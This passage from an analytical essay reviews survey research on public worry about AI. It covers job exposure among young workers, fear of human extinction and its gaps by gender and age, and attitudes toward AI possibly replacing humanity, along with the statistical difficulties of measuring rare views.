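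Education makes a bigger difference. Holding constant the share of graduates in each occupation halved the estimate to nine points and left it only marginally significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case holding education constant would remove part of AI's effect.

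The trend also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, leaving about 17 that need another explanation.

The size of the national decline is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only two in a large government survey. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, and differed most on education, health and public administration. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the changes.

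Other data offer some support for a fall in hiring. Anthropic found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. It found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes in a review that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

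Public opinion may depend less on whether AI caused the decline than on whether young people blame AI for it. Their concern about AI in daily life kept rising after 2023, while concern in older age groups levelled off or fell, which fits the timing of the hiring slowdown. But having an exposed job can't be the main source of concern at every age. In June 2026, people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, were the least likely to tell Pew Research Center that AI would reduce the number of jobs, yet the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

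The payroll study also found that employment fell more steeply, on average, among young women than among young men. If losing access to jobs were an important cause of the gender gap in perceived risk, that gap should have grown as the declines continued. In Pew's surveys, it has stayed roughly the same since 2024, although a change confined to people in their early twenties would barely affect those totals.

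### Does job worry lead to fear of extinction?

People can worry about their own jobs, about AI's effects on society or about human extinction, and they can have one of these worries without the others. For example, a retired teacher has no job to lose but may worry about her grandchildren's prospects, and a programmer may expect to be replaced but dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

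People who have one worry about AI tend to have others. In Clearer Thinking's study, the average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, so one concern typically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another (0.48² ≈ 0.23). The correlation between concern about job losses and concern about superintelligence may be higher or lower.

Even a correlation of that size would carry little of the gender gap from jobs to extinction. With the shares estimated above, women's jobs are about 0.2 standard deviations more exposed than men's. If the link between exposure and job worry were 0.3, and all of the 0.48 were the effect of job worry on extinction concern, exposure would make women

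$$0.2\times 0.3\times 0.48\approx 0.03$$

standard deviations more concerned about extinction than men. On a question where 45% of people are concerned, that is about one percentage point, and only among people with jobs.

The true effect is probably smaller, because a general dislike of AI can make someone worry about both jobs and extinction. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, found that among 472 people in Serbia, negative attitudes to AI predicted concern about existential threats from ChatGPT. These attitudes cover much more than employment, so the result doesn't show that fear for one's job leads to fear for humanity.

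Age is a clearer test because the gap in extinction concern was so wide. In April 2023, the youngest and oldest Americans were already 30 points apart. Most of the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs came later, so the hiring slowdown seen in payroll records can't have caused much of that gap, although young people could already have feared for their careers.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure to AI of any occupation in Anthropic's data, at 75%, but in YouGov's early 2026 survey, people who had ever worked in the technology industry were hardly more concerned about extinction than Americans in general. Many of them were never programmers, and people who choose the industry may be unusually optimistic about it. Still, if having an exposed job strongly increased fear of extinction, the difference should have been larger.

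## Do the gaps extend to accepting the replacement of humanity by AI?

No known published survey asks people directly whether it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, so any gaps by gender, age or education are unknown. Studies of related questions show that few people would welcome human extinction, and that older people disapprove of copying a human mind into a computer more than younger people do. These studies don't show who would accept AI as humanity's successor.

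### Why worry doesn't settle the matter

Someone who thinks replacement is likely and bad has good reason to worry about it. Someone who thinks it is just as bad but unlikely will worry less, and someone who thinks it is likely and acceptable may not worry at all. As a rough approximation, worry is the probability $p$ that a person gives an outcome, multiplied by how bad the person thinks it would be, $b$:

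$$\text{worry}=p\times b.$$

Suppose younger people put the chance of replacement at 20%, older people put it at 10%, and both rate its badness at 90 out of 100. If worry is chance multiplied by badness, their scores are 18 and 9. The young are twice as worried, as they were about extinction in YouGov's April 2023 poll, even though both groups think replacement would be equally bad. Two groups can also be equally worried but disagree about how bad replacement would be. A group that gives it a 30% chance and a badness of 30 has the same score, 9, as one that gives it a 10% chance and a badness of 90.

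If people reasoned this way, researchers could work out $b$ from the other two numbers. But *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that people's priorities don't follow the formula closely. In March 2023, some of the study's 568 American participants took a 10- to 15-minute course in multiplying probabilities by stakes. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5% among people who took the course and 12% among those who didn't. Yet both groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare and education (−0.69 and −0.68 on a scale from −3 to 3). Priority is not the same as worry, but if a large difference in probability can leave priorities unchanged, it would be unwise to infer people's values from their worry and probability estimates.

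### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Coleman and colleagues also asked about values directly. In March 2024, for example, they asked Americans, "Would it be good or bad if humanity went extinct", specifying that no human being would ever live again and that this would happen in the next 100 years.

| Sample | Good | Neither | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, July 2022 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% |
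| 143 people in China, February 2023 | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% |
| 251 Americans, March 2024 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% |

The participants came from online recruitment platforms, so the results are not national estimates. The paper doesn't break down the answers by gender, age or education, though the researchers have published their data.

People could view replacement more or less favorably than these answers suggest. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed everyone. They considered painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. An AI successor might preserve much of that progress, and a gradual replacement in which people had fewer children might hurt nobody. But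 replacement would still leave no future generations of humans to protect.

A person can also call extinction bad and still accept a successor. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. But they also argue that if climate change or an incurable virus brought humans close to extinction, it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve and hand down that value. Someone who shared this view would answer "bad" to Coleman and colleagues' question.

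Other people see replacement as a goal. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, which criticizes them, quotes one advocate who wants AI developers to create a "Worthy Successor" with more ability and moral value than all of humanity. It also attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. A survey question about acceptance would have to distinguish people who want this outcome from those who would only prefer it to an empty planet.

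How much people care about a successor may depend on what they think extinction would destroy. Schubert and colleagues explored this with an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. Choosing the latter means judging extinction to be uniquely bad, because that difference is mostly the loss of humanity's future.

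| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Few people chose the second difference in the standard version, which suggests that most were thinking about the deaths. People chose it more often when nobody died or when the researchers drew attention to the future, although the American result for infertility was not quite statistically significant.

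None of the versions of the experiment included AI. In the version with the excellent future, participants were also told that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". They might have objected to the loss of human beings, human culture or so much happiness. AI successors could preserve the culture and might be happy themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would see replacement as almost as bad as extinction or as much better.

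The researchers compared the versions but did not compare men with women. Their only weak evidence about education or age comes from a separate sample of University of Oxford students. Among people who saw the standard version and gave the expected ranking, 37% of the students and 23% of the British sample judged extinction uniquely bad. But only 66% of the students gave that ranking, compared with 83% of the British sample. As a share of everyone who saw the standard version, the figures are 24% for the students and 19% for the British sample, which are too close to show a difference.

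Ratings of how people feel about an outcome can be misleading too. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Germans rated AI destroying humanity at −43.4% on a scale from negative to positive, which was less negative than their ratings of AI making political decisions (−50.2%) and AI knowing their secrets (−45.7%). Yet few people would choose extinction over an AI that knew their secrets. Participants may have reacted less strongly to the destruction of humanity because they thought it unlikely, in which case their ratings reflected how likely the outcome seemed as well as how bad it would be.

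### Copying a mind into a computer

Research on mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's consciousness to a machine, reports results by gender, age and education. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues had participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body to replace his brain cells one at a time and copy each cell's function to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a seven-point scale.

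The gender gap varied between samples and shrank when the researchers held interest in science fiction fixed:

| Sample | Gender gap | Gap with interest in science fiction fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans, online | 0.19 points | 0.01 points |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.43 points | 0.14 points |
| 221 visitors to the same library | 0.61 points | 0.29 points |

For the first two samples, the last column also controls for religiosity. The American gap was not statistically significant even before that adjustment, but both Finnish gaps were. Controlling for interest in science fiction narrowed the gap, so the group that approved more, probably men, must also have been more interested in science fiction.

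In the larger Finnish sample, interest in science fiction accounted for about half of the gap between men and women in acceptance of mind uploading. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval reached 0.64 points, as large as the original gap. Laakasuo and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that Finnish men and women with the same exposure to science fiction are equally accepting of mind uploading.

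Age had a more consistent effect. In all three samples, each additional year of age was associated with about 0.02 points more disapproval, so a 70-year-old would be expected to score about 0.8 points higher than a 30-year-old. The age effect faded when the researchers also controlled for moral values and sensitivity to disgust. Education made no significant difference in the two samples where they tested it.

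People who cared about moral purity, a concern with keeping body and soul free from degradation, objected most strongly. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters also disapproved more, even when their concern for purity was the same. In the American sample, religious people disapproved more too. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a later study of 1,007 people, found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their existence mattered.

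If these objections carried over to AI successors, people could reject replacement without fearing it. For instance, someone who believes that only humans have souls might see a world of happy machines as empty, even if it came about peacefully. Asking that person about danger would not reveal the objection.

But approval of mind uploading may have little to do with approval of replacement. The scientist in the story chooses to be uploaded, everyone else stays human, and his own mind apparently survives, whereas an AI successor need not continue anyone's mind. Laakasuo and colleagues also found that people who feared death were more approving, which suggests that they saw uploading as a way to stay alive. The researchers drew the same conclusion from their finding that people who condemned suicide approved more of uploading. However, they describe their scale as giving higher scores to people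 who accept suicide, which would reverse that finding.

Approval did not differ significantly between versions in which the scientist moved his mind to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. But only about 40 people read each version, so the experiment could have detected only large differences.

### Respect for AI, and rule by it

People who think an AI could be sentient, or able to feel, might find it easier to accept as humanity's successor. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% supported banning it, so at least 7% supported both. This group would presumably want sentient AI to be treated well if it existed, but would prefer that nobody created it. Many of those who supported banning sentient AI were also among the 63% of respondents who supported banning AI smarter than humans.

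Two Sentience Institute figures cited in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) are a stronger sign that most people would reject replacement. The institute found that 71% of Americans believed people should treat sentient AIs with respect, and 85% believed AIs should remain subservient to humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% held both views. Wanting AIs to stay subservient is hard to reconcile with welcoming them as humanity's replacement. If everyone answered consistently, no more than about 15% of Americans would welcome replacement, though some of the 85% might still accept an AI successor if humans were going to die out anyway.

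Researchers already measure moral concern for AI separately from fear of it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read about a hypothetical assistant called Corion. Separate sets of questions covered how people should treat AIs, including whether it is wrong to damage them without their consent, how threatened participants felt, and whether they wanted to ban advanced AI. A question about replacement would also need its own scale, because someone can think it wrong to harm an AI and still be appalled by the idea of AI replacing humanity.

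The Sentience Institute's researchers could add a question about AI replacing humanity to surveys they already run. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) asked US adults about existential risks from AI, regulation and whether AI is sentient in one survey. The researchers could then see whether people who worry about extinction also object more to AI successors.

Giving AI political power is closer to replacement than giving it rights is. Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) covers likely US voters aged 18 to 39. It found that 41% supported, including 21% who strongly supported, a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. These results don't show an age gap without the same figures for older voters.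 Supporters may also want AI to govern humans better, not to replace them.

The clearest gender difference on a related question comes from an older survey, which YouGov conducted for Zhang and Dafoe in June 2018. Men were more supportive than women of developing high-level machine intelligence. People with high incomes and people with experience in technology were also more supportive. The survey question measured support for developing powerful AI, which most supporters probably imagined working for people rather than replacing them.

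### Why a small poll could miss a large difference

If few people accept replacement, the gap between any two large groups must be small in percentage points. Suppose that 5% of the population accepts it and the population consists of two groups of equal size with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$. Then

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}=5\%,$$

so the two shares add up to 10%, and the gap can't exceed ten points. Yet one group may accept replacement far more often than the other:

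| First group | Second group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 points | 1 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1.5 |
| 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | No limit |

Comparing this gap with the gaps in worry in percentage points would be misleading, because odds ratios can reverse the ranking. The age gap in concern about extinction in April 2023 (60% against 30%) was five times as wide as the gap between the invented acceptance shares of 8% and 2%. But the odds ratio is higher for acceptance (about 4.3) than for concern (3.5).

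A small poll would probably miss a gender gap in these views, or at least fail to distinguish it from chance. In Coleman and colleagues' 2024 sample, 17 of 251 Americans said human extinction would be good. The sample had 122 women and 129 other participants, nearly all presumably men. If men were twice as likely as women to give this answer, we would expect it from about 8.9% of the men and 4.5% of the women. That gap of about 4.5 points would have a margin of error of about 6.1 points. The gap would be barely statistically significant if men were roughly three times as likely as women to give this answer, with 13 men and 4 women doing so.

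A larger sample would solve this. If 6.7% of men and 3.3% of women accepted replacement, a poll would need about 1,330 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With weights as uneven as in YouGov's August 2025 poll, it would need about 2,300. Detecting the same difference within each age group would take several times as many respondents.

Careless answers are a harder problem, because even a few can make up a large share of a rare response. If one in ten of the Americans in the 2024 sample had picked at random from "good", "neither" and "bad", they would have produced about half of the 6.8% who said "good". Carelessness can vary a lot between samples. In their earlier surveys, Coleman and colleagues excluded 13 of 198 American recruits and 59 of 202 Chinese recruits for failing an attention check.

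If one group is more careless than another, random answers can also create a gap that isn't there. Suppose 3% of both men and women truly accept replacement, but 12% of men and 3% of women answer a yes-or-no question at random. The poll would then show acceptance among

$$0.88\times 3+0.12\times 50\approx 8.6\%$$

of men and

$$0.97\times 3+0.03\times 50\approx 4.4\%$$

of women. Men would look about twice as accepting, and a larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking the question twice in different words and counting only people who gave the same answer both times.

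### What the explanations of worry would predict

Each proposed explanation of the gaps in worry implies something about acceptance. These are predictions that nobody appears to have tested:

| Explanation of a gap in worry | Prediction for acceptance of replacement |
|---|---|
| Women see more danger in most things | Women accept it less when the question leaves the outcome open |
| Women are more averse to uncertainty | Women accept it less, but the gap closes if a good outcome is certain |
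| A minority of white men see very little risk | Most acceptance comes from a small group of men, while other men agree with women |
| Men use AI more | Men accept it very slightly more |
| Women's jobs are more exposed to AI | Almost no gender gap |
| Women and older people doubt that superhuman AI will exist | No gap by gender or age |
| Young people have more years to lose | The young accept it less if it would happen in their lifetimes |

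The gender gap in AI use would create a difference in acceptance too small for an ordinary poll to detect. If 7% of users and 4% of non-users accepted replacement, the 8.5-point gap in use would make men's and women's acceptance differ by only $0.085\times 3\approx 0.3$ points.

Pollsters could test the prediction about uncertainty by randomly assigning people one of two questions. One would ask about AI systems replacing humanity, without further details. The other would add that the systems were certain to be conscious and happy and that no human would suffer. If women's reluctance came from uncertainty, the gender gap should disappear in the second version, as it did in the *PNAS Nexus* experiment when the job gains were certain. If the gap stayed the same, men and women would seem to disagree about the value of humanity itself.

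For age, even the direction of the gap is unclear. Young people have more to lose from a replacement that happens soon, but they are more accepting of mind uploading than older people are, and if that attitude extends to AI successors, they should be more accepting of those too. A 25-year-old might hold both attitudes, dreading replacement in 2040 but not minding if it happened in 2500.

Optimism could also give men a stronger reason than women to object to replacement, even though men worry less about AI. Among the 183 Americans in one of Schubert and colleagues' studies, those who expected a better future for humanity tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). American men are more optimistic than women about AI's effects on society, but this reasoning applies only if that optimism extends to humanity's future in general.
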